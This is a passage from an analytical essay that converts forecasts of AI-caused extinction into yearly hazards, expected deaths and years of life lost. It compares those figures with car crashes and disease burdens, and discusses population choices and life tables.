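| AI catastrophe, tournament experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.020% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.027% |
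| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

The tournament's experts placed the highest yearly risk between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters did the same for catastrophes, but their yearly risk of extinction keeps rising after 2050. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the yearly risk is highest before 2030, but only slightly. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, the first period lasts about four and a half years instead of four, and its yearly rate falls to 0.22%, close to the 0.21% for the next two decades.

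Comparisons with today's diseases depend heavily on the shape of the curve. For a population of 8.3 billion, the constant rate from the experts' extinction forecast gives 3.2 million expected deaths a year. Their forecasts for separate dates give 200,000 a year before 2030 and 4.5 million from 2030 to 2050. For the superforecasters, the constant rate gives about 400,000 deaths a year, but the rate up to 2030 gives about 1,000.

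Which of these figures to use depends on the decision. A bed net prevents malaria deaths within a few years, so its benefit is best compared with this year's burden. AI safety research done now could reduce the risk in 2040. Counting only the risk in 2026 would miss most of what the research might prevent, so the average over the period is a better guide to its possible benefit.

The stepwise rates also have a statistical weakness, because each comes from subtracting medians for separate dates. Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities of extinction by 2050 and by 2100: 0% and 10%, 5% and 5%, and 6% and 6%. The medians are 5% and 6%, so subtracting them gives one percentage point of risk between 2050 and 2100. But two of the forecasters see no risk in those years, and the third sees ten percentage points.

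The remedy is to calculate each person's rate for each period before taking a median or a mean. Means don't have this problem, because the difference between two means is the mean of the individual differences. When the Forecasting Research Institute measured AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, it calculated the ratio for each respondent before taking the median, which was 67% for experts if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

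### Averaging over slow and rapid progress

Combining LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress needs a weight w, the probability of rapid progress:

P = w × P(rapid) + (1 − w) × P(slow)

This calculation should come before the conversion to yearly rates. With w = 50%, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.54% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. The yearly hazards are then about 0.135% up to 2030, 0.125% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.063% after that. The median experts' forecasts do not include a value for w, so the user has to choose one. The probability by 2100 is 3.6% at w = 20% and 8.4% at w = 80%.

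Averaging the two hazards directly would give slightly too high a rate for later years, because the more dangerous scenario becomes less likely the longer people survive. Suppose that one scenario carries a 50% chance of extinction by 2050 and the other carries none, and that both look equally likely today. If people are still alive in 2050, the dangerous scenario's weight falls from a half to a third. With LEAP's numbers the error is at most about 2%, but it grows quickly when the scenarios differ more.

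### Surviving everything else

AI can only kill the people whom other disasters have left alive. Seen from today, expected deaths in a future year are

population in that year × AI hazard in that year × chance that humanity reaches that year

The last factor must include every cause of extinction. Ord's estimates for the century to 2120 are one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes and one in ten for AI. If both are treated as extinction, each with a constant hazard, there is about a 7% chance that something other than AI causes extinction during the century. Including this risk lowers expected AI deaths from 7.9 million to 7.3 million in the hundredth year, and from 8.3 million to 8.0 million a year on average over the century.

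This correction is easy to apply twice. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 has presumably allowed for a nuclear war or a pandemic causing it first. If so, P ÷ T is already correct, and multiplying it by the chance of surviving the other risks would count them twice. The survival factor applies to the hazard, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then.

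The correction hardly matters for the superforecasters, since their median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. That figure came from a separate question, and their medians for individual causes don't add up to it. In Hadshar's tables, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroid impacts sum to 0.47%, less than half the overall figure.

Catastrophes with survivors reduce later deaths by less than extinction does. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. If these non-AI catastrophes kill about a third of humanity on average, they lower the expected population at the end of the century by less than 2%.

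### Risk per century and risk for all time

Keeping the rate and the cumulative probability apart matters much more over longer periods. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. In this model, the expected future is worth four centuries of human existence if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

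He also argues that many calculations of the value of preventing extinction confuse the risk per century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Cutting the cumulative risk by even one in a hundred million is possible only if the risk per century becomes very low. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity must have at least a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. At a constant rate, that requires a risk below two in a million per century. Someone who puts the present risk at 20% per century and claims such a cut is therefore implicitly assuming that the risk will fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay there.

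Expected deaths per year are a rate, so using them avoids this mistake as long as the forecast has an end date. They also give prevention a different value than the constant-risk model does. In that model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%, because a species that faces a 20% risk every century has a shorter expected future. If we count only deaths among people alive now, halving the 20% risk prevents ten times as many expected deaths as halving the 2% risk.

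Most replies to Thorstad reject the constant rate. Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which new technology makes extinction likely until people learn to control it. Thorstad accepts that this would make preventing extinction now far more valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, and the chance of surviving ten is 11%. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon.

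*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that safety doesn't have to be certain to have a large effect on humanity's long-term prospects. It suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something, such as a benign world authority or the settlement of space, will secure our long-term survival. At a constant extinction risk of 10% per century, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 0.003%. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is zero instead, that figure rises to just over 5%.

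Another reply distinguishes risks that recur from risks that people run once. A sailor might fall overboard on any day of a voyage, but the danger of raising the sail ends when the sail is up. If building superhuman AI is like raising the sail, the total risk may be fixed while its date is unknown, and a constant hazard describes it badly. But a transition can also create a lasting danger, as the invention of nuclear weapons did, so the comparison doesn't rule out a constant hazard for AI.

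A hazard can also depend on how much people spend on safety. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* examines an economic model in which the hazard is a constant × C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the hazard. Doubling both outputs multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − β), so growth that raises both at the same rate lowers the hazard only if β is larger than ε. The article calls this a vast simplification and the model's conclusions not very robust.

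### Extinction and car crashes

A well-known comparison from 2016 shows how a public claim based on a yearly rate can go wrong. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) claimed that extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person, if the rate it took from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, was correct. On 29 April Robinson Meyer repeated the claim in The Atlantic, and *Human extinction isn't that unlikely* (2016) applied it to the average American's lifetime.

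The calculation had four steps:

1. One American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, which is 0.0106%.
2. Over a lifetime that comes to about 1 in 120, or 0.83%.
3. The Stern Review's figure for extinction was 0.1% a year, and over a century that compounds to 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%.
4. Extinction therefore looks much more likely to kill the average American.

*Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier 2016) converts the 1 in 120 to 1.2% instead of 0.83%, overstating it by nearly half. A more serious problem is that the 9.5% covers 100 years while the 0.83% covers a lifetime. Over 80 years, the extinction risk is 7.7% and the crash risk is 0.85%, a ratio of about nine. This is still well above five, so the arithmetic was sound if the 0.1% annual risk was correct.

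Nicholas Stern assumed the 0.1% annual rate for an economic model, where he used it to discount the welfare of future people. He did not derive it from evidence about asteroids, wars or anything else. He rejected counting future people for less merely because they live later, but accepted a small discount for the possibility that they will never exist. At 0.1% a year, welfare a century from now has about 90% of the weight of welfare today.

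Sandman traces how the assumption came to be reported as a finding. According to the report's main text, the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, but a full-page quotation in the same report called the figure an "estimate". Meyer then based his article on it. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the Global Priorities Project, which had produced the report with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an erratum that linked to the criticism. The Atlantic also corrected its article, but its correction misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is ten times too high. Cook (2016) concluded in *The end is nigh!* that the episode did not inspire much confidence in work on existential risk.

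Even after the correction, Phil Torres wrote in June 2016 that extinction was nearly ten times as likely to kill a person as a car crash, in an article that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished. He mentioned that Stern's number was only an assumption, but then took other people's estimates of 19%, 25% and 50% for this century and concluded that existential catastrophe was 19, 25 or 50 times as likely as death in a crash. Those estimates covered different events, some of which people could survive. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, which Torres co-wrote, also used the Stern rate and put the ratio at 9.5 or more.

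The 0.1% rate also appears in charity evaluation. SoGive, a group that reviews charities, lists it as a reasonable allowance for catastrophic risk in a discount rate, alongside its own estimate of 2.3% and the 1.4% that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses. Compounding makes the differences between these rates much larger. Over a century, 0.1% a year becomes 9.5%, 1.4% becomes 76% and 2.3% becomes 90%.

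The statistician Salil Mehta objected to the arithmetic as well as the source. His article *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* points out that the average American has about 43 years left to live, not 100. That is a fair objection to the 9.5%, but a shorter period reduces both risks, so the ratio barely changes. Over 43 years, the extinction risk is 4.2% and the crash risk is 0.46%, which is still a ratio of about nine. Mehta also notes that crash risk varies with age and that rounding 0.0106% to 0.01% makes the claim look stronger. That is true, but the rounding only raises the ratio from 9.4 to 10.

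Mehta's own correction is weaker. He lowers the 0.1% to 0.02% by multiplying it by two thirds, because lives are shorter than a century, and by one third, because he expects the risk of a rare event to start low and build up. The first adjustment shortens the period for extinction but not for crashes. The second has no basis if the hazard is constant, since the early years are then as risky as later ones, however long the average gap between events.

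His historical argument is more useful. Only two events in the past 2,000 years have killed a large enough share of humanity to meet his threshold, and Sandman, using 10%, also counts two, both pandemics. That is a rate of 0.1% a year, which happens to match Stern's assumption. But those pandemics left most people alive. If a typical event kills a tenth of humanity, the average person's chance of dying in one is 0.01% a year, about the same as an American's chance of dying in a traffic crash. Two events are very little evidence for a yearly rate, and both happened before modern medicine and nuclear weapons.

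A fair comparison uses yearly rates for both risks, and forecasts instead of Stern's assumption. According to CDC's *Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths*, crashes killed 11.1 of every 100,000 Americans in 2019, or 0.0111%.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Multiple of the US crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death in a car crash, US, 2019 | 0.0111% | 1 |
| Extinction, Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 9.0 |
| AI extinction, reference case | 0.105% | 9.5 |
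| AI extinction, tournament experts, constant rate to 2100 | 0.039% | 3.5 |
| AI extinction, tournament experts, up to 2030 | 0.0025% | 0.2 |
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters, constant rate to 2100 | 0.013% | 1.2 |
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters, up to 2030 | 0.0013% | 0.1 |

So the ratio in the 2016 claim should not have been presented as a finding, but a weaker version of the claim is plausible. At a constant rate, any extinction probability above 1.1% per century exceeds an American's risk of dying in a car crash, and the superforecasters' total for all causes is just above that. For extinction to be more than five times as likely, its probability would have to be at least 5.4% per century. Before 2030, both groups' forecasts put the risk of extinction well below the risk of dying in a crash. The 1.1% threshold falls to about 0.5% in the 28 other high-income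 countries that CDC used for comparison, where crashes kill an average of 4.8 people per 100,000 each year.

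## Choosing the population

Turning a yearly extinction rate into expected deaths requires deciding whose deaths to count. The crude calculation multiplies a yearly rate of 0.1% by the 8.3 billion people alive now, and uses the same 8.3 billion for every year of the century. But by 2100 most of those people will have died of other causes, and billions of others will have been born.

Three populations are reasonable to use: everyone alive this year, everyone alive in the year when extinction happens, or only the people alive today, followed until they die. In the reference case, all three give 8.7 million expected deaths for 2026. For 2100, they give 8.1 million, 9.9 million and 1.3 million respectively.

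### Three formulas

Let h be the annual hazard, 0.105% in the reference case, and let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t. S is 97.5% for 2050 and 92.5% for 2100. Let N(t) be the world population in year t, and G(t) the number of people alive today who would still be alive in year t if no extinction had happened. Seen from today, expected deaths in year t are:

- h × S(t) × N(2026), if this year's population stands in for every later one
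- h × S(t) × N(t), for the projected population
- h × S(t) × G(t), for the closed group of people alive today

The group is closed because nobody can join it.

| Population | People in 2050 | People in 2100 | Expected deaths, 2026 | Expected deaths, 2050 | Expected deaths, 2100 | Total over the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's, held fixed | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.7 million | 8.5 million | 8.1 million | 830 million |
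| Projected | 9.6 billion | 10.2 billion | 8.7 million | 9.9 million | 9.9 million | 980 million |
| Closed group | 6.35 billion | 1.3 billion | 8.7 million | 6.5 million | 1.3 million | 390 million |

The century totals for the second and third rows are rough. United Nations (UN) projections end in 2100, so the total for the projected population assumes about 10.2 billion people from then until 2126. The total for the closed group assumes that the group shrinks linearly between the dates in the table and is almost zero by 2126.

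### Everyone alive this year

GBD counts a year's deaths among the people living in that year, so the matching figure for expected AI deaths is this year's hazard multiplied by this year's population. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* (Visic) gives the UN figure for world population on 1 July 2026 as 8.30 billion.

The GBD totals are for 2023, when the world had slightly fewer people, but this hardly matters. Using the 2024 population of 8.16 billion would give 8.6 million expected deaths instead of 8.7 million.

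Holding the population at 8.3 billion is the right choice for comparing AI with malaria or road crashes today. It is less suitable for a whole century because it leaves out the growth that demographers expect. In the reference case, this lowers the century's total by about 15%.

### Everyone alive when it happens

Estimating how many people an extinction would kill, including people not yet born, requires a population forecast. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Population Institute's *8 billion population projections* (2025) cites the same edition's projection of 9.6 billion for 2050.

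The 2024 edition is still the latest. In July 2026 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new one that month, but Our World in Data's *Population & Demography* gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next update.

In the reference case, expected deaths are 9.9 million in both 2050 and 2100 because population growth and the falling chance of survival almost cancel out. The population is 6% larger in 2100, but humanity is about 5% less likely to survive to 2100 than to 2050.

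The UN's projection may be too high. Between 2013 and 2024, the UN raised its probability that the population would stop growing this century from about 30% to 80%. It also lowered its forecast for 2100 by about 700 million people, mainly because women in some of the largest countries were having fewer children than it had expected. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024.

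Under the UN's scenario of low birth rates, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, which would reduce expected deaths for 2100 from 9.9 million to 6.8 million. According to pln-pskov.ru's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, the 2026 study *Terra Incognita* also projects a peak of about nine billion, around 2056, if present trends continue.

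A difference of 30% in the population of 2100 is small beside the eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters.

An average over the century should be compared cautiously with disease figures for a single year. The reference case averages 9.8 million expected deaths a year, but deaths from ordinary causes will also change as the population grows and ages. The UN expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995. Dementia will probably kill far more people in 2060 than it does now, so dividing the century average for AI by dementia deaths in 2023 would overstate AI deaths relative to dementia deaths.

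### Only the people alive today

Some philosophers hold that only people who already exist matter morally, or that they matter much more than people who might exist later. *Ethics of existential risk* cites Jan Narveson's 1973 work as an example, and points out that extinction could still be among the worst things imaginable on such a view because it would cut short the life of everyone now living. Someone who holds this view would count expected deaths in the closed group.

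The UN's age tables give the size of this group in 2050. Everyone under 25 in mid-2050 will have been born after mid-2025. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) puts the number of people under 25 in 2050 at 3.25 billion. Subtracting them from a total population of 9.6 billion leaves 6.35 billion people who were already alive in 2025, or 77% of the 8.23 billion alive then.

By 2100, everyone in the group will be at least 75. Pew Research Center gives about 2.4 billion people aged 65 and over in that year, so those aged 65 to 74, who will have been born after 2025, must be subtracted. Liu's tables imply that about 1.3 billion children will be born and survive infancy between 2025 and 2035. If about 85% of them are alive in 2100, they will make up 1.1 billion of the 2.4 billion, leaving 1.3 billion people from today's population. The 85% is an assumption, but even if all of those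 children were alive in 2100, the group would still have 1.1 billion members.

The future size of the closed group depends on how long people live, not on birth rates, so doubts about future fertility do not apply to it. A medical advance that added ten years to everyone's life would leave more of today's population alive in 2100, so an extinction then would kill more of them.

Over the century, the reference case gives about 390 million expected deaths in the closed group, compared with the crude 830 million. The average living person's chance of being killed by AI is therefore 4.7% (390 million divided by 8.3 billion). This is less than half of the 10% chance of extinction because many people would have died of other causes before an extinction late in the century.

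The date of the danger therefore matters more for the closed group than for the other populations. If Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is right, expected deaths are about 800 million in the closed group and about 860 million in the projected population. The choice of population makes little difference for a near-term risk because almost everyone alive today will still be alive in 2030. For a risk spread evenly over a century, the projected population gives two and a half times as many expected deaths as the closed group.

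Lewis (2018) concludes in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that, if only people who exist now count, spending money to cut the risk in 2028 is worth less than spending the same amount to cut it in 2018, because some of the people it would protect will have died. His estimate covers a single year, 2018. He assumes an extinction risk of 1% per century, or 0.01% a year, and a population of 7.6 billion, which implies 760,000 expected deaths.

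A reader who replied to Lewis made a similar estimate for a longer period, assuming a one-in-ten risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth of its size. That comes to $1 billion ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion) = $125 for each life saved. The estimate uses today's population of 8 billion, but the closed group would average only about 6.1 billion over the 50 years, which raises the cost to about $160. The 1% reduction is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the choice of population is a minor part of the uncertainty.

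Lewis also describes a different view, on which the people who count are those who will exist whatever we do. A bomb set to go off in 1,000 years would harm the people alive then, although none of them exists yet. The projected population suits this view better than the closed group does. But another reader objected that small changes today alter which people are conceived later. Hardly any particular person is certain to exist in a hundred years, so a view of this sort has to be based on how many people there will be, not which ones. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, since N(t) is just the number of people.

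None of the three populations includes the people who would have been born if humanity had survived, and expected deaths exclude them by definition. On what Lewis calls the total view, creating a happy life is as good as extending one by the same number of years, and the lives of these people make up nearly all of the loss from extinction.

### The risk to one person

The closed group can be as small as one person. That person's chance of being killed by AI in year t is the hazard times the chance that humanity has survived until then times the chance that the person has not died of anything else. Adding these yearly chances gives the person's risk over a period or a lifetime. In the reference case, somebody with 60 years left has about a 6% chance of dying in an AI extinction, and somebody with 15 years left has about a 1.6% chance.

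In 2022, a 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, made a calculation of this kind for his next 30 years. He used three inputs:

1. The probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in each year came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.
2. The probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived, 7.9%, came from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.
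3. The probability of dying at each age from any other cause came from British actuarial tables.

He multiplied each year's probability of AGI by 7.9% and summed the results to 2052, which gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI. That implies a 47% chance of AGI by 2052, since 3.7 ÷ 7.9 = 0.47. According to the actuarial tables, his chance of dying from other causes by 2052 was 5.3%. AI's share of his total risk was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%, which made it his most likely reason to die young.

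As he pointed out, the 41% depends on the 30-year period. Over 80 years, his chance of dying from other causes would have been close to 100%, while his risk from AI could not have exceeded 7.9%.

The bigger weakness is that Carlsmith's estimate is for existential catastrophe, so counting all of it as death makes the 3.7% too high by an unknown amount. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe arrives in the same year as AGI and that British death rates stay constant. The author expected medicine to improve, which would raise AI's share. He also left out pandemics, nuclear war and other global catastrophes, and later conceded that this was doubtful.

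Both AI inputs were soon out of date. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and that same year Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. The author had already said he found the published numbers too low.

The method still works with other numbers. The table keeps his 5.3% for other causes and, in every row but the first, replaces the 3.7% with a forecast of extinction alone. The rows for the tournament's two groups use each group's constant yearly rate to 2100.

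| Forecast | Chance of dying because of AI within 30 years | AI's share of all risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 calculation | 3.7% | 41% |
| Reference case | 3.1% | 37% |
| Tournament experts | 1.2% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 0.15% | 3% |
| Hinton's 10% within ten years, no risk afterwards | 10% | 65% |

Some forecasts would make AI a young man's most likely cause of death before age 53, but the superforecasters' figure would put it below several ordinary causes.

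### Why the risk ranks higher among the young

Extinction kills everyone, so the hazard is the same for a child as for a pensioner. The risk of dying from other causes varies greatly with age. An American in their seventies is more than a hundred times as likely to die in a given year as an American aged 5 to 14. Extinction therefore makes up a larger share of a child's risk of death than of a pensioner's.

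The next table compares the reference case's hazard of 0.105% a year with rounded US death rates from the early 2020s.

| Age | Yearly chance of dying, all ordinary causes | AI hazard as a multiple of it | AI's share of the combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 | 0.015% | 7 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 40 | 0.24% | 0.4 | 30% |
| 70 | 2.0% | 0.05 | 5% |

In the reference case, an American's yearly risk of being killed by AI is the same in every row, about 1 in 950. That is about equal to the risk from all other causes combined at age 20, and a twentieth of it at age 70.

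Lower forecasts reduce every figure in the column. At the tournament experts' constant rate of 0.039% a year, an American aged 5 to 14 would still face a risk of dying from AI 2.6 times the risk from all other causes, but at age 20 the AI risk would be less than half the risk from other causes. At the superforecasters' 0.0049%, it would be a third of the risk from other causes even for the children.

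Children in poorer countries die at higher rates, so the US comparison exaggerates how large the risk from AI would be relative to other causes of death for children worldwide. Liu's tables allow a rough estimate of the worldwide death rate. The world had 1,364 million people aged 5 to 14 in 2025, and the UN expects 1,360 million aged 10 to 19 in 2030. These are the same people five years later, so about 0.3% of them will have died, or 0.06% a year. The 4 million deaths are a small difference between two large rounded numbers, so the true rate could easily be 0.04% or 0.08%.

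Visic's age table gives 1,357 million children aged 5 to 14 in 2026. At an annual death rate of 0.06%, about 800,000 of them would die in a year from ordinary causes. The reference case adds 1.4 million expected deaths from AI (0.105% × 1,357 million). On those numbers, AI would be the leading cause of death for school-age children worldwide, with more expected deaths than all other causes combined.

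The pattern does not hold for the youngest children. The UN reports just under 5 million deaths of children under five in 2023, among about 650 million children of that age. That is roughly 0.75% a year, seven times the reference hazard, because the risk of death is so high in the first weeks of life.

The people who would die in an extinction are also younger, on average, than those who die from heart disease and cancer. People under 25 are 40% of the world's population, so they account for 40% of expected deaths from extinction. People aged 65 and over account for 10.6%, although they make up most of the deaths from heart disease and cancer.

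Extinction necessarily kills the same fraction of every age group, but a smaller catastrophe may not. One that killed a tenth of humanity might mostly kill the old, as COVID-19 did, or young men, as wars often do. Assuming that it killed a tenth of every age group would then give the wrong age distribution of deaths, even if the total was right.

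## From deaths to years of life lost

In the reference case, AI causes 8.7 million expected deaths in 2026. Converting them into years of life lost (YLL) requires the ages of the people who would die, because a death at 5 costs many more years than a death at 80. Extinction kills everyone, so the number of deaths at each age is the number of people of that age:

YLL if extinction happens = sum over all ages of (people at that age × remaining years in the life table at that age)

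Multiplying the result by the annual hazard of 0.105% gives the expected YLL for the year.

### The sum in age bands

StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives United Nations figures for the 2026 population by five-year age band. According to *Changes in health in England, with analysis by English regions*, GBD researchers multiply the deaths in each band by the years of life remaining at the average age of those who died in it. In an extinction, that average is close to the middle of the band.

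The remaining years come from GBD's standard life table. According to IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*, the table uses the lowest death rate observed at each age, in any year, among places with more than 5 million people. It gives how many more years someone could expect to live if they faced those rates for the rest of their life.

WHO uses a table with slightly longer life expectancies, which *Reflection on modern methods* (Martinez, Soliz and colleagues, 2019) reproduces for each age band. GBD's table gives 74 remaining years at age 15, 3.0 fewer than WHO's, and 25.7 at age 65, 2.2 fewer. The GBD values below are estimates based on those two differences. They are 3 years below WHO's up to age 15. The gap then narrows evenly to 2.2 years at 65, and at older ages the values are 8% below WHO's. An error of half a year at every age would change the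 total by 1%.

| Age | People (millions) | Remaining years, GBD table | Years lost, GBD (billions) | Remaining years, WHO table | Years lost, WHO (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642 | 86.4 | 55.5 | 89.4 | 57.4 |
| 5–9 | 668 | 81.5 | 54.4 | 84.5 | 56.4 |
| 10–14 | 689 | 76.5 | 52.7 | 79.5 | 54.8 |
| 15–19 | 666 | 71.6 | 47.7 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| 20–24 | 629 | 66.7 | 42.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
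| 25–29 | 605 | 61.8 | 37.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| 30–34 | 596 | 56.9 | 33.9 | 59.6 | 35.5 |
| 35–39 | 605 | 52.0 | 31.4 | 54.7 | 33.1 |
| 40–44 | 554 | 47.2 | 26.1 | 49.7 | 27.5 |
| 45–49 | 491 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 44.8 | 22.0 |
| 50–54 | 463 | 37.5 | 17.4 | 39.9 | 18.5 |
| 55–59 | 433 | 32.8 | 14.2 | 35.1 | 15.2 |
| 60–64 | 380 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| 65–69 | 296 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 |
| 70–74 | 243 | 19.1 | 4.7 | 20.8 | 5.1 |
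| 75–79 | 167 | 15.1 | 2.5 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| 80–84 | 95 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| 85 and over | 79 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| All ages | 8,301 | 55.4 | 460 | 58.0 | 482 |

With GBD's table, an extinction in 2026 would take about 460 billion years of life, or 55.4 years per person. In the reference case, the expected loss for 2026 is therefore about 485 million YLL. Using the century's average rate of 0.1% a year instead of the hazard would give 460 million.

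People under 25 are 40% of the population but account for 55% of the years of life lost, while people aged 65 and over are 10.6% of the population and account for 3%. As *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)* explains, the method assigns some remaining years to everyone who dies, including those aged 100 or more, so even the oldest people add to the total.

The 55.4 years lost per death do not depend on the probability of extinction, so YLL change in proportion to expected deaths under any other forecast. The constant rate from the 2022 tournament's AI experts gives 3.2 million expected deaths and about 180 million YLL a year. The superforecasters' rate gives about 400,000 expected deaths and 23 million YLL a year. Hinton's forecast of 10% within ten years gives about 4.8 billion YLL a year, compared with 1.81 billion from all causes in 2023.

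### The choice of life table

GBD and WHO both use tables more favourable than the mortality of any large population today. GBD takes each death rate from a large population that has already achieved it. Martinez and colleagues explain that WHO uses the highest national life expectancy projected for 2050, because even the lowest observed death rates include some preventable deaths. WHO considers many people alive today likely to reach the resulting lifespans.

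A third option is to use the world's actual death rates. Global life expectancy at birth is 73.8 years in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes. About 3.7% of children die before age five, so those who reach five can expect about 71.6 more years. At 65, women could expect 18.6 more years in 2016 and men 15.7, according to *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 333 diseases and injuries*. If remaining life expectancy falls in a straight line between ages 5 and 65, and more slowly after that, the average person alive has about 45 years left.

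| Life table | Years lost per person | Years lost in an extinction | Expected YLL for 2026, reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBD standard | 55.4 | 460 billion | 485 million |
| WHO standard | 58.0 | 482 billion | 507 million |
| World's actual death rates (rough) | 45 | 375 billion | 395 million |

Using WHO's table raises the total by about 5%, and using actual death rates lowers it by about 18%. Both changes are far smaller than the gaps between forecasts.

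The main argument for a single ideal life table is that a death at a given age should count the same wherever it happens. If researchers used each country's own table, the death of a 30-year-old in a country with poor health care would count as fewer years lost than the same death in Japan. National tables also understate the years lost to preventable deaths, because their life expectancies already include the current risk of dying early.

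A national table can still be the better choice for other purposes. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses current Dutch life tables because its results inform Dutch health policy, and those tables may best represent what policy can gain. It recommends a reference table for comparing countries.

For extinction, actual death rates arguably give a closer estimate of the years people would have lived. But anyone comparing AI with diseases in GBD has to use GBD's table for both. Mixing the tables would bias the comparison, and switching both to actual death rates would make AI look worse relative to diseases of old age, because the loss from an extinction would fall by 18%, while the loss from a death at 65 would fall by a third, from 25.7 years to about 17.

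GBD's table also changes between editions. Life expectancy at birth was 86.02 years in the 2013 edition's table and 86.59 in the 2015 edition's, according to *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*. The estimates above imply about 89 for the 2019 edition. Adding three years at every age raises the extinction total by about 5%, and raises the burden of diseases that kill older people by proportionally more, so the extinction and disease figures should ideally use the same table.

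These tables don't allow for large improvements in medicine. Lewis mentions that some survivors might live extremely long lives if humanity avoids extinction. If today's children could expect to live to 150, for example, each would lose about 60 more years in an extinction than GBD's table assigns. Nobody has a reliable forecast of such gains, and applying one only to extinction would make its burden incomparable with that of malaria, whose victims would also have gained from longer lives.

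The first GBD study, for 1990, weighted years of life differently by age and discounted future years, typically at 3% a year. GBD has since dropped both practices. Discounting alone would reduce the average loss in an extinction from 55 years to about 26, and the loss from a death at 65 from 25.7 years to about 18.

### Why an extinction death costs more years than a disease death

Extinction would cause almost twice as many years of life lost (YLL) per death as the average death in 2023, which caused about 30. The average person alive in 2026 is about 34.3 years old, based on the UN's age bands, while the average age at death in 2023 was 63.4.

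Deaths from chronic disease show the difference most clearly. Martinez and colleagues use WHO's estimates for 33 countries in the Americas in 2015. Cardiovascular disease, cancer, diabetes and chronic respiratory disease killed 3.93 million people there and caused 85.1 million YLL, or 21.6 per death. About 62% of those who died were 70 or older, compared with 7% of the region's population. With GBD's lower figures for remaining life expectancy, the same deaths would average about 20 YLL each.

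Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, caused the highest age-adjusted rate of YLL of any single disease in the group. It also kills mainly older people, so about 20 years per death is a reasonable estimate here too. An extinction death accounts for 2.8 times as many. If 8.7 million people died of heart disease, they would lose about 175 million years of life, compared with 485 million for the same number of deaths in the reference case.

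Diseases that kill small children, by contrast, take more years per death than an extinction would. A baby who dies in the first days of life loses about 89 years by GBD's table, 1.6 times as many as the average person would lose in an extinction. Counting YLL instead of deaths therefore raises AI's burden relative to heart disease and dementia, and lowers it relative to birth complications.

The ages of the dead matter even more for a catastrophe with survivors. Suppose that one kills a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people:

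- If it kills the same share of every age group, it costs about 46 billion years.
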